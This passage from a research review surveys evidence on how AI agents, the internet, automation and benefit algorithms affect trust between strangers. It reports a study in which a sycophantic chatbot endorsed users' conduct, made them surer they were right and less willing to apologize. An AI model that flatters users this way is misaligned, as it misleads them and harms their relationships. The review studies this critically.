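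These studies avoid the problem of lost human contact, since each compares one kind of AI with another. But participants only watched or read about the machines and never dealt with them. Kim and McGill also asked the 195 people in the first study about their general attitude towards humans. On a seven-point scale, those who had watched a robot dance averaged 5.12 and those who had watched it do parkour averaged 5.01. The difference was not significant, although the dance group was more willing to impose unpleasant conditions on workers. So people may treat others worse without liking humanity any less. Kim told Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, that the research does not suggest AI is inherently harmful to social life.

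Advice from AI can also change how people treat someone they already know. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that tended to endorse whatever they had done. Compared with people whose chatbot was less flattering, this group were more convinced that they were right, and their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower. The flattering answers also mentioned the other person less often. Because everyone used a chatbot, we cannot tell how much of the difference was due to harm from the flattering one rather than benefit from the other. Either way, a chatbot's maker could change the outcome by making it less flattering, though users rated the flattering version more highly.

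### When the bots are more generous than the people

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues found in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025) that generous AI can lead people to expect too much of strangers, which is a different danger from people treating each other worse.

One experiment adapted the trust game for 675 participants. In each round, a "selector" could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates, who would then receive 30. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the replies. Partners changed every round. In some groups, all the candidates were human. In others, half were bots running on GPT-4o, and nobody told the participants.

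The bots returned 19.10 points on average and the humans in the same groups returned 11.38. The bots were easy to spot in principle, because their messages were about two and a half times as long. Yet selectors chose humans and bots about equally often. They expected similar returns from both, underestimating the bots by 5.43 points. Their expectations of humans were accurate at first, but by the last round they expected 13.69 points from human candidates and got 9.73. In the all-human groups, expectations matched returns.

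Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors attributed the bots' kindness to humans. A selector who couldn't tell humans from bots would reasonably expect a return of about 15 points, the average across both, but this is too high for humans alone. Rising expectations explain only part of the final gap between expected and actual returns from humans. Between the first and last rounds, expected returns rose by about 1.9 points, while actual returns fell by about 3.1. The last-round figure is imprecise because it rests on 15 groups.

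Even so, the mistake could lose a selector points, because investing in a human returned 9.73 on average, less than the 10 the selector could have kept. The buyer in the earlier example became overconfident in the same way when an AI service made dishonest sellers behave well.

Over the whole game, humans who competed with generous bots returned about as much as candidates in the all-human groups, so the competition did not make them more trustworthy. This doesn't contradict Harrell and Traeger's finding that people copy good partners, because Jiang's candidates only competed with bots for investment and never received anything from them.

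In the second study, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and half the groups also saw a label on each candidate. At first, the labels made selectors less likely to choose bots, and those who invested chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds. That share fell to 42% in the last five rounds as selectors learned from experience that the bots returned more. Selectors who saw labels also lost less money through poor choices than those who didn't.

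Labels did not significantly reduce how much selectors overestimated the returns from human candidates. In the final round, selectors who saw labels expected 13.43 points from a human, but human candidates in their groups returned an average of 12.22 over the game. Disclosure therefore helped people choose between humans and bots, but there is no good evidence that it corrected their expectations of humans.

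This experiment comes nearer than the others to measuring generalized trust, because selectors had to predict how a series of strangers would behave. It lacks only a final stage in which selectors deal solely with people they know are human. If they kept their inflated expectations, they would trust too readily until somebody took advantage of them. Such losses might eventually leave them less trusting than people who had never dealt with a bot, a possibility Jiang and colleagues raise when they warn that untrustworthy humans could exploit misplaced trust.

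### From one session to lasting trust

Most of these experiments took place in a single sitting, with little at stake. Harrell and Traeger's participants typically finished in about ten to thirteen minutes and earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $4. Tey and colleagues asked for the rating immediately after the conversation with the AI, and they say nobody knows how long the effect lasts. They suggest a "cool down" period before people who have been using AI make important judgements about others, which would help only if the effect wears off.

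The experiments are good evidence that an encounter with a machine can change how someone treats the next person, but poor evidence about lasting generalized trust. A player who defects straight after ten rounds with a robot is most likely showing a temporary change in mood or habit. None of these studies reports an effect on the standard question about whether most people can be trusted. Kuwabara asked participants about people in general a day or two after the experiment on contracts, and researchers could easily do the same with AI.

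A brief effect might still matter if it recurred every day. Someone who consults an AI before each meeting could spend much of their working life in the slightly harsher state that Tey and colleagues measured. But people might also get used to moving between machines and humans. Tey and colleagues found that experience with conversational AI made no difference to the size of the effect, which is weak evidence against such adaptation. However, they excluded people with almost no experience, and they compared different people instead of following the same ones over time.

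Two studies looked for effects beyond a single session, and both found little. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to users of the discussion site Reddit, some from an apparent person and some from a labelled bot. Each award came with a reason, such as praise for the user's logic or news that they had won a lottery. Across 2,442 observations, the awards did not make people more active or increase the response to their later posts. Recipients of lottery awards from a bot wrote less over the next 12 hours than users who got nothing, but Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without applying the statistical correction they had planned, so this result may be due to chance. The study also measured activity and tone, so it might miss a loss of trust in users who posted as often as before.

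In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks. They assigned some to chat with the companion chatbot Replika for at least ten minutes a day and others to play word games for the same time. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's relationships or on their social health, a measure that includes a sense of belonging in their community. Because the control group played games instead of talking to a person, the study measures the effect of adding AI to someone's life, which Harrell and Traeger's design could not do.

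The result is encouraging, but the study was small. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would have less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Tey and colleagues found. An average can also hide differences between people. Participants who saw Replika as more human reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more, and they also tended to want company more. Guingrich and Graziano did not control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so they cannot say whether seeing it as human caused the impact. They also did not measure trust in strangers, which three weeks of chatting to Replika may not have affected at all.

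## Field studies of the internet, social media and online platforms

People have used the internet for decades, so studies of it can show how years of ordinary use affect trust, which a half-hour experiment cannot. A fair comparison is hard to find because people who spend a lot of time online differ from those who don't, and may have trusted strangers more or less to begin with. Economists have therefore looked for cases where accidents of engineering or geography gave some people a better connection than others.

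### Time taken from other people

*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2021) used the length of British telephone wires to study how broadband affected people's habits. Engineers laid out the network in the 1930s, when a home's distance from the local exchange made no difference to a phone call. Broadband later ran over the same copper wires, and its signal weakens with distance, so its speed roughly halves over the first two kilometres. The study used a household survey that followed the same people from the 1990s to 2017. It tested whether the habits of people who lived near an exchange changed differently from those of people further away once broadband took off in 2005. Before then, distance had made no clear difference to how people's habits changed.

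The table shows the estimated effect of living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange, and so having a faster connection.

| Outcome | Period | Average share | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part in any organization | 2005–17 | 28% | −1.28 (−1.95 to −0.61) |
| Takes part in a political party | 2005–17 | 3% | −0.56 (−0.88 to −0.24) |
| Takes part in a voluntary service group | 2005–17 | 5% | −0.50 (−0.96 to −0.05) |
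| Talks to neighbours at least weekly | 2005–08 | 39% | −0.07 (−0.85 to 0.70) |
| Meets friends at least weekly | 2005–08 | 46% | −0.04 (−0.88 to 0.81) |
| Says most people can be trusted | 2005–08 | 38% | +0.38 (−0.65 to 1.40) |

Relative to these averages, participation fell by nearly 5% overall and by 19% in political parties. Geraci and colleagues conclude that fast internet drew people away from activities that take time and serve a common purpose, but not from their friends. An earlier draft (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2018) also reported a fall in offline interaction, but the final estimates do not support this.

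Trust in strangers did not fall detectably. This is only weak evidence against Putnam's theory, which predicts that trust will fall when people leave associations. Even if taking part in an organization made someone 10 percentage points more likely to trust others, a 1.28-point fall in participation would lower trust by only 0.13 points, far too little for this survey to detect. The trust data also end in 2008. Geraci and colleagues point to research suggesting that people mostly inherit their level of trust from earlier generations. If so, four years of broadband would hardly change it.

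Another of their figures is hard to reconcile with the idea that broadband caused the fall in participation. People who lived 1.8 kilometres closer were only about 0.9 percentage points more likely to report having broadband at home. Even if all those additional users had left a club, that would not account for the whole fall. Either faster connections changed the habits of people who would have had broadband anyway, or people's answers about broadband are unreliable. Geraci and colleagues consider the answers unreliable because many people didn't know what kind of connection they had.

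The effect may also depend on what people do online. In parts of East Germany, the telephone company had installed glass fibre that turned out to be incompatible with broadband. A study that used this mistake as a natural experiment found no significant effect of internet use on political engagement or volunteering. Geraci and colleagues note that in 2005 British users were more likely than Germans to shop and play games online, while Germans were more likely to use the internet to learn, keep in touch and follow public affairs. They also cite Italian research which found that broadband reduced political engagement at first, but that social media later revived it in new forms. Early effects of AI on civic life might likewise fade or reverse as people find other uses for it.

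Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook give a cleaner comparison, because the researchers choose at random who leaves. As Geraci and colleagues summarize them, an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that using Facebook reduces the time people spend together face to face. That experiment and another by Roberto Mosquera and colleagues also found that social media spread political information and interest in politics. These findings suggest that the same technology can reduce human contact while helping citizens follow what their government is doing, but they do not cover trust in strangers.

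### Meeting strangers online

Social media also bring people into contact with strangers they would not otherwise meet. Sabatini and Sarracino (2015), in *Online social networks and trust*, studied the effect of social media on trust in Italy, using national household surveys from 2010 and 2011 with about 50,000 respondents. Respondents answered the standard trust question and rated how likely a stranger, a neighbour or the police would be to return a lost wallet.

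In a simple comparison of internet users, people on sites such as Facebook and Twitter were more likely than the others to say that most people can be trusted, but this may be because trusting people are keener to join. To test whether using the sites affects trust, Sabatini and Sarracino used regional differences in broadband coverage in 2008, which depended partly on how mountainous a region was. They estimated how far coverage predicted the use of social networks, and then whether this predicted use was associated with higher or lower trust. With this method, social networking appeared to reduce trust.

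The estimated effect on the standard question is −0.57, with a standard error of 0.27. The paper calls this a marginal effect, which would mean a fall of 57 percentage points, but it is more plausibly a coefficient from a probit model, a statistical model for yes-or-no answers. If so, someone with a 30% chance of trusting strangers would have about a 14% chance after joining a social network. The 95% interval for the latter figure runs from 5% to 28%, so the effect could be very small or very large.

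This method works only if broadband coverage is related to trust solely through social networking. Broadband also brings news, films and shopping, and mountainous regions differ from flat ones in many ways besides their internet connections. Sabatini and Sarracino adjusted for regional income, but they had no earlier answers from the same people. In their other results, the estimated effects on expecting a wallet back from strangers (−0.90), neighbours (−0.81) and the police (−0.97) were similar. If unpleasant strangers online were the cause, one would expect trust in strangers to fall most. Similar falls in all three look more like a difference between regions that affects every kind of trust.

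Sabatini and Sarracino advise caution about cause and effect and call for data that follow people over time. The British study found no fall in trust. It deserves more weight because it uses such data, although most of its trust data predate social media.

Their proposed explanation is that people in a room usually hold back from insulting one another, but online they can insult a stranger and switch off the device. Users may conclude from this that people are worse than they had thought. An AI assistant that softened its user's messages, or answered hostile ones on the user's behalf, would hide this behaviour. So even if social media did lower trust in Italy, AI intermediaries could have the opposite effect.

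Strangers behave best on trading and sharing platforms, because bad ratings lose sellers business. Volvovsky (2020), in *Revisiting Economic Action and Social Structure*, observes that many people now get into a stranger's car or buy a used car unseen without hesitation. Volvovsky also cites surveys in which 82% of American consumers read online reviews and 76% trust them as much as a recommendation from family or friends.

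Volvovsky argues that a rating is informative only if the reviewer and the reader share a standard of good conduct. Nearly everyone agrees that someone selling a car should disclose its faults. People agree much less about what business partners owe each other when their plans go wrong, so they still rely on people they know for such dealings. Even a simple loan can depend on unwritten expectations. Volvovsky describes research on microcredit in which borrowers defaulted more often after a strict loan officer replaced a flexible one, and also after the opposite change.

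Trust in a platform does not necessarily extend to strangers elsewhere, who have no rating to lose, and Kuwabara's study of eBay users found little evidence that it does. If Volvovsky's argument is right, any carry-over should be greatest in simple dealings, where everyone has the same idea of honesty, and smallest in the informal cooperation that no platform rates.

### Warnings about AI in the news

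Now that AI is in use on existing platforms, researchers can study its effects outside the laboratory. Some worry that people who can no longer tell real pictures from fake ones will stop believing anything. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025).

In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took an online quiz. About half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The others saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken. Readers answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the geography questions.

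Right after the quiz, those who had tried to spot the AI pictures were more worried about disinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations. Most readers were already very worried, so this was a rise of about 0.2 points on a 0 to 6 scale. They also had slightly less trust in all six news outlets and platforms they rated, which ranged from public broadcasters to TikTok. An index of trust in all six fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91, on a scale with a maximum of 3.

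Yet over the next three days, these readers' daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% compared with the other group's, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after the first five days. Five months later, they were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which means roughly a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable, but affects careful newspapers less than other sources. For example, a reader might believe 95% of what a careful newspaper publishes and 70% of what appears on social media, then 93% and 60% after learning about AI fakes. The reader trusts both less, but the newspaper's lead has grown from 25 to 33 percentage points, so a subscription is worth more.

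People might respond to strangers in a similar way. A tenant who suspects that AI wrote every landlord's email could trust landlords less in general and rely more on a letting agency that checks them, or on a friend who knows one. A survey of generalized trust would show the drop, even though the tenant still rented from strangers whom someone had vouched for. This is speculative, because the experiment measured trust in news sources, not in people.

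The effect on attitudes may also have been brief. In later results, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report a February 2026 survey of a different sample that found no effect on concern about disinformation or on trust in any outlet. Nearly everyone in that sample gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the top score for trust, which left little room for a difference, but there was room for one in the other outlets. The researchers have also registered a larger experiment, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), in which some of about 150,000 subscribers receive an article on how to spot fake videos. Its main outcomes are reading and subscriptions, so we may learn little about trust from it.

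The quiz taught readers that AI pictures could fool them, but it did not deceive them with a false story. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports an online experiment that also found that such warnings alone can reduce belief in news. The AI pictures themselves may matter less than the warnings. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and many participants could not correctly recall where the picture had come from. The experiments on rental profiles and LinkedIn posts similarly suggested that suspicion of AI did more damage than the writing itself.

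### Petitions that AI helped to write

People have also begun using AI to write appeals for strangers' support. Change.org, a site where anyone can start a petition, introduced a tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the changes in those three countries with the changes in Australia. They did this to avoid attributing to the tool any trend that all four countries shared, such as a general increase in petition length.

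The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with the tool during those 11 weeks. The median petition grew from 110 words to 164, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became 23% more similar to one another. Before the tool arrived, writers had mostly used short verbs such as "stop" and "let" in their titles, but afterwards "implement" and "establish" became more common.

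Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to AI were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so the true effect could be a moderate fall or a small rise. Corpus and colleagues also found no improvement in the share that reached ten signatures. The results were similar among people who wrote petitions both before and after they had the tool, so a change in who was writing does not explain them.

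Before the tool existed, longer petitions with a richer vocabulary tended to succeed, possibly because people who cared enough to write at length also cared enough to ask friends and neighbours to sign. AI lets people write long petitions without that commitment. Some readers may also have recognized the AI style and been put off, but the researchers did not measure what readers thought of the petition writers, so the study cannot show whether trust played any part.

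The result also matters for oversight because petitions are one way for citizens to press for change. The tool made petitions easier to write, but it did not lead people to start more of them. A tenant protesting an eviction like Laura Mack's could have a polished petition in minutes, but would still need to find people willing to sign it.

### From platforms to agents

On most of these platforms, people still dealt with one another. A buyer on eBay chooses a seller, sends money and waits to see what arrives. An Airbnb guest may meet the host, and a Change.org user decides whether to support a stranger's cause. Each can learn something about how strangers behave, even if ratings or rules improve that behaviour. When an AI agent finds the seller, agrees the price, arranges delivery and leaves the review, its user has almost no chance to learn this.

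AI agents can reduce people's experience of strangers, even where online platforms increased it. Suppose someone used to deal with 20 strangers a year, and an online marketplace adds another 30, giving them 50 chances a year to see how strangers behave. If an AI agent then takes over 40 of those dealings, 10 remain, fewer than before the marketplace existed. Studies of the rise from 20 to 50 cannot show the effects of a fall from 50 to 10.

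The studies are more informative about other uses of AI. The British results are a reasonable guide to what may happen if AI takes up people's free time, though people can associate less with one another without any measurable change in trust. The newspaper experiment is relevant wherever people learn that AI could have made what they are looking at. The petition study is the closest to AI that writes for someone, but in that study a human reader still decided whether to respond.

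Agents may also support dealings between strangers that earlier platforms could not. Volvovsky's theory implies that ratings are of little use when people's standards differ. An assistant with information about its user's standards could look for reviewers who share them, or query the other side's assistant about how it would handle a dispute. People might then deal with strangers in matters they now keep for friends and long-standing partners, but they would be relying on the assistant's judgement of those strangers instead of forming their own.

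Some services already remove part of the direct dealing between strangers, and would make a better comparison than eBay. Some holiday hosts greet their guests, for example, while others leave a key in a box. If a rental company assigned guests to the two arrangements at random, researchers could ask them the standard trust question some months later. The effect of one stay would probably be too small to detect, so the study would need to recruit frequent travellers and keep each of them in the same arrangement for a year or more.

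## Studies of automation at work and in public services

Automation can affect people who never use an AI assistant. They may lose a job to it, or it may replace an official they used to deal with. Both kinds of change began long before today's AI, so researchers can follow their effects over years.

### Losing a job

Laurence (2015), in *The redundancy trauma*, used a British survey that recorded people's trust in others and their employment histories from age 33, in 1991, to age 50, in 2008. After adjusting for education, social class and type of work, people made redundant in those years were 5% less likely to trust others at 50, and nearly 9% less likely if work was a large part of their identity. Linton (2015), in *Being 'laid off' leads to a decade of distrust*, reports slightly smaller figures for the same research, 4.5% and 7%, based on almost 7,000 adults.

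In *(Dis)Placing Trust*, Laurence (2014) reported that the distrust extended beyond employers and lasted at least nine years. People who had lost a job only between the ages of 33 and 41 were just as distrustful at 50 as those who had lost one more recently, whether or not they had found work since. Distrustful people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so Laurence took their earlier answers about trust into account. Physical health, mental well-being and people's sense of control over their lives did not explain the effect either.

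Using Swiss data, Mewes (2021) found in *Scarred for Life?* that unemployment reduced trust as much when it followed education, military service or care work as when it followed a job. The loss therefore seems to come from being out of work and searching for it, rather than from workers feeling let down by their employer and concluding that other people will let them down too. Finding a job restored only part of the lost trust.

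The Swiss and British results differ on age. Mewes and Saaranen (2025), in *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, compared the same people's trust at different times between 2002 and 2023. Unemployment in youth had a lasting negative effect on trust, which was larger after repeated or longer spells. Unemployment in mid-life had no lasting effect, but Laurence found one among people who were all at least 33 when they lost their job. Saaranen (2025), in *Trust in Time*, points out that some older Swiss respondents may have been unemployed before they joined the survey. If so, they may already have lost trust by their first interview, and a later spell might have reduced it little further.

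The effect also depends on how common unemployment is. *Scar effects of unemployment on generalised social trust* (Azzollini, 2023) compared European countries and found that unemployed people were less trusting than others where unemployment was low, but not where it was high. Mewes found a similar pattern among Swiss cantons and concluded that a rapid rise in unemployment should not by itself cause a general fall in trust. A likely reason is that people feel less ashamed of being out of work when many of their neighbours are too.

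Some evidence suggests that most people's trust recovers. Dawson (2019), in *How persistent is generalised trust?*, found in a large British survey that people's trust changes but tends to return to its long-term level. Saaranen found that an unusually large share of Swiss respondents became less trusting during the pandemic in the spring of 2020, and that most recovered within months. In May 2020, *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* found no sign that losing a job because of the pandemic affected generalized trust, although people may have expected to return to work soon.

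Even if redundancy lowers people's trust for good, it may barely change a country's average level of trust. Laurence counts 2.7 million redundancies in Britain's recession, or a little over one adult in 20. If each of those people became 5 percentage points less likely to trust others, the share of all adults who trust others would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point.

*Experiences matter* (Mewes, Fairbrother and colleagues, 2021) gives a much larger estimate for the United States. The researchers used three rounds of interviews with the same Americans between 2006 and 2014, and found that job loss, income and confidence in political institutions all affected trust. Social ties did not, which fits poorly with Putnam's theory. They then estimated how trust would have changed if unemployment, confidence in institutions and satisfaction with income had stayed at their levels of the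 early 1970s. The lasting effects of unemployment and falling confidence in institutions might together explain about half of the decline in American trust up to 2018. But this estimate applies relationships measured over eight years to almost half a century, and people who come to distrust others may lose confidence in institutions as a result.

If the Swiss findings hold elsewhere, AI could damage trust more by keeping young people out of work than by displacing older workers. Redundancy counts would then miss the people whose trust is most likely to suffer, such as a school leaver who spends a year looking for a first job because AI now does the junior work.

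### Exposure to robots and AI

Most research on automation and public attitudes measures how exposed people's occupations are to machines, whether or not anyone has lost a job. Exposure does not always lead to unemployment. In most European countries, robot adoption raised employment, mainly because fewer workers left or lost their jobs.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots may already have changed which jobs people hold, so the researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before automation. They then measured each person's exposure to automation by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with more exposure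 were more likely to support the radical right.

Anelli and colleagues measured voting, which is a poor substitute for trust in strangers. Jerg (2023), in *New forms of economic risk and political attitudes*, notes that Scandinavian countries have some of the world's highest levels of trust and consistently elect populists. Average social trust in Europe also did not generally decline between 2002 and 2018, while many populist parties were gaining votes. Jerg related the automation risk of people's occupations directly to their social trust, but used surveys that interview different people each time, so the data cannot show whether anyone's trust changed as their job came under threat.

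Studies of AI exposure have a similar gap. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* compares people in 26 European countries and finds more support for the radical right in occupations whose tasks overlap with those described in AI patents. Lower political trust seems to account for part of the link, but this is trust in institutions, not trust between strangers. *Automation and political realignment* (2025), however, followed British workers from 1991 to 2008 and found no significant turn towards authoritarian values among those in routine jobs.

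In two experiments reported in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo and colleagues (2026) presented AI as either replacing or creating jobs to about 1,200 people in Britain and another 1,200 in the United States. Those who saw AI presented as replacing jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The researchers also found that, in a survey of 37,097 people across 38 European countries, those who expected AI to replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy.

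This is a more direct threat to oversight than a fall in trust between strangers. But the experiments measured what people said about a future they had just read about. *Unemployment, Trust in Government, and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Bauer, 2018) studied people in Switzerland and the Netherlands who actually became unemployed. Their satisfaction with life clearly fell, but their trust in government and satisfaction with democracy changed little or not at all. The effect of reading about job losses may therefore fade, unless people blame politicians more for job losses caused by AI than for other job losses.

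Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived robot threats reduce pro-social tendencies*, study more directly how people treat strangers. Across several studies, people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others, apparently because they were more anxious about society as a whole. The effect was mainly on their willingness to help people outside their own group. One would expect a loss of generalized trust to appear in how people treat such outsiders, but the researchers measured willingness to help, not trust.

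### Two benefit scandals

Rothstein and Stolle's theory that people judge strangers partly by how officials treat them gives another reason to worry about automation. A faulty rule in software can harm everyone it applies to, which may be many more people than one bad caseworker could mistreat. Claimants may also find nobody willing or able to correct the mistake.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't seem to match and the person failed to supply evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The system would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while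 on benefits, and would demand money back. Staff had previously done more to check such discrepancies, but the scheme left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. According to the Federal Court, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and that it had made many people feel like criminals.

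In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a model gave applications a risk score and raised the score if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show why it had flagged them. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay a whole year's benefit or more, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

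Software was only part of the problem in the Netherlands. Officials chose to pursue the families, and for years judges upheld the demands for full repayment, so parents could draw conclusions about people as well as software. In Australia, too, senior officials and ministers kept the scheme going despite warnings. According to Rothstein and Stolle's theory, both affairs should have lowered victims' trust in strangers.

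The inquiries established what governments had done and how it had hurt people, but they did not compare victims' generalized trust before and after, and nobody has shown that the harm reduced it. Statistics Netherlands recorded a steep fall in trust in parliament between 2020 and 2022, with no comparable fall in trust in other people. This suggests the public as a whole blamed the state. But the pandemic and other political disputes also affected these figures, and a national average could easily hide a large change among the victims.

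False accusations may also damage trust among people who were never accused. When a government announces that it has caught hundreds of thousands of people claiming too much, other citizens may conclude that many of their neighbours cheat. Later news that the debts were false might correct this impression, but only for people who hear it. Researchers could test this by showing people the original announcement, with or without the correction, and then asking the standard trust question.

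### Comparing human and automated decisions

The scandals involved bad systems, so they cannot show whether people object to automation itself. Experiments can test this by keeping the decision the same and changing only whether a person or an automated system makes it.

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge decisions about employees. They considered an algorithm as fair and trustworthy as a human manager for tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, but trusted it less for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. *In AI we trust?* (2020), by Theo Araujo and colleagues, found a more favourable response in a survey experiment with 958 Dutch adults about decisions in the media, health care and justice. For decisions with serious consequences, participants often rated AI at least as highly as human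 experts. But the cases were imaginary, and the study appeared before the childcare inquiry reported.

How officials explain a decision may matter as much as who makes it. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen presented participants with a refused visa and a suspected case of welfare fraud, and varied what they learned about the algorithm involved. Explaining the decision increased trust more than letting outsiders inspect the algorithm. It also made the human official seem somewhat more trustworthy, although the results differed between the two cases.

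This last finding suggests that people judge officials by the software they use, as Rothstein and Stolle's theory requires. The theory also requires that people's judgments of officials shape their judgments of strangers, which these experiments did not test.

### Services with less room for bribery

On the same theory, automation could also raise trust. Software replaces an official who might ask for a bribe or favour a relative, and a claimant who expects prejudice from a caseworker may prefer it. People may also think better of each other, since they have no reason to suspect that a neighbour paid to jump the queue.

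The best evidence that digital systems reduce corruption comes from India and does not involve AI. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a new way of paying pensions and public works wages in Andhra Pradesh. Recipients proved who they were with a card linked to their fingerprints. The state introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. Payments became faster and more predictable, less of the works programme's money was lost before it reached recipients, and recipients overwhelmingly preferred the new system.

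*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the same researchers, examined a later reform in the state of Jharkhand that had worse side effects. Stricter identity checks for subsidized food eventually reduced corruption, but between 1.5 and 2 million people entitled to the food lost access to it at some point. Families that cannot get their rice have little reason to consider the system fair, even if they no longer have to pay bribes.

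These experiments show that automation can remove some of the conduct thought to destroy trust, but not that generalized trust rises as a result. Comparing countries wouldn't show whether it does, because countries with high social trust also tend to digitize their services faster. Researchers could test this better by asking the standard trust question in places that receive a new system early and in places that receive it late. The random order of the rollout in Andhra Pradesh would have allowed this.

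### Teachers who use AI to write to parents

Many public employees now use AI for part of their work but still deal with people themselves. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and four administrators and one student. Nine of the teachers would let AI draft or largely write their lesson plans, but 11 would not use it at all to encourage or comfort a student.

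The teachers disagreed about using AI to write messages to parents. Of the eight whose position was clear, two refused to use it, two would accept only ideas or checks from it, three would edit a draft it wrote, and one gave different answers for different messages. One teacher expected parents who found out that AI had written a message to conclude that the school did not care about their child. Another was willing to tell students about AI's part in an assessment but not in a welcome note, because the note was meant to show care.

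Several government-school teachers also refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though an answer key would have made the marking easy to check. They expected students to look for evidence of the teacher's effort. This fits the experiments in which people punished AI users, and it suggests that automation can have a drawback even when it is accurate, because students may think that the teacher couldn't be bothered to mark their work.

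The student was more forgiving than some of the teachers expected. She or he accepted AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. Discovering hidden AI use would be a reason for the student to seek help from someone else. Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest that a disclosure should describe what the teacher checked and changed, not just state that AI was used.

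One student's opinion is weak evidence, and the researchers interviewed no parents. They call for experiments to test whether this kind of disclosure changes students' and parents' trust.

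## What cross-national surveys show about trust in people and institutions

National surveys should show any large-scale weakening of trust between strangers that AI has already caused. Pollsters have asked about trust in dozens of countries for decades, and no other evidence covers so many people for so long. But trust also varies enormously between countries, and changes over time, for reasons unrelated to AI.

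### How much countries differ

Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) reports that the share of adults who said most people can be trusted ranged from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden across 25 countries. The median was 59% in the 16 high-income countries and 27% in the nine middle-income ones. Income does not fully explain the differences, since the United States had the highest output per person but about as much trust as Spain or Indonesia.

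Differences within a country can also be large. In France, 61% of more educated adults trusted most people, compared with 35% of less educated adults. In Australia, 80% of people aged 50 and over trusted most people, compared with 55% of those under 35.

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, also finds large differences between countries. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, more than 60% of people in Norway and Sweden said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10% in Brazil, Colombia and Peru. Pew's figure for Brazil was higher, at 22%, probably in part because the two surveys offer different alternatives to "most people can be trusted".

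These gaps make it useless to compare countries that use a lot of AI with countries that use little. Rich countries tend to have more AI and more trust, so the comparison would make AI appear to increase trust. Following each country over time is more informative.

### Trends before and after chatbots

The best-known decline in trust in other people happened in the United States, nearly all of it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew's poll of 2023–24 also found 34%.

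Silver and colleagues list many possible causes of the decline, including political polarization, income inequality and more time spent alone, but do not claim to know which mattered. They show that much of the decline happened as younger generations, each less trusting than the one before, replaced older ones. In the 2023–24 poll, 44% of Americans aged 65 and over trusted most people, compared with 26% of those under 30.

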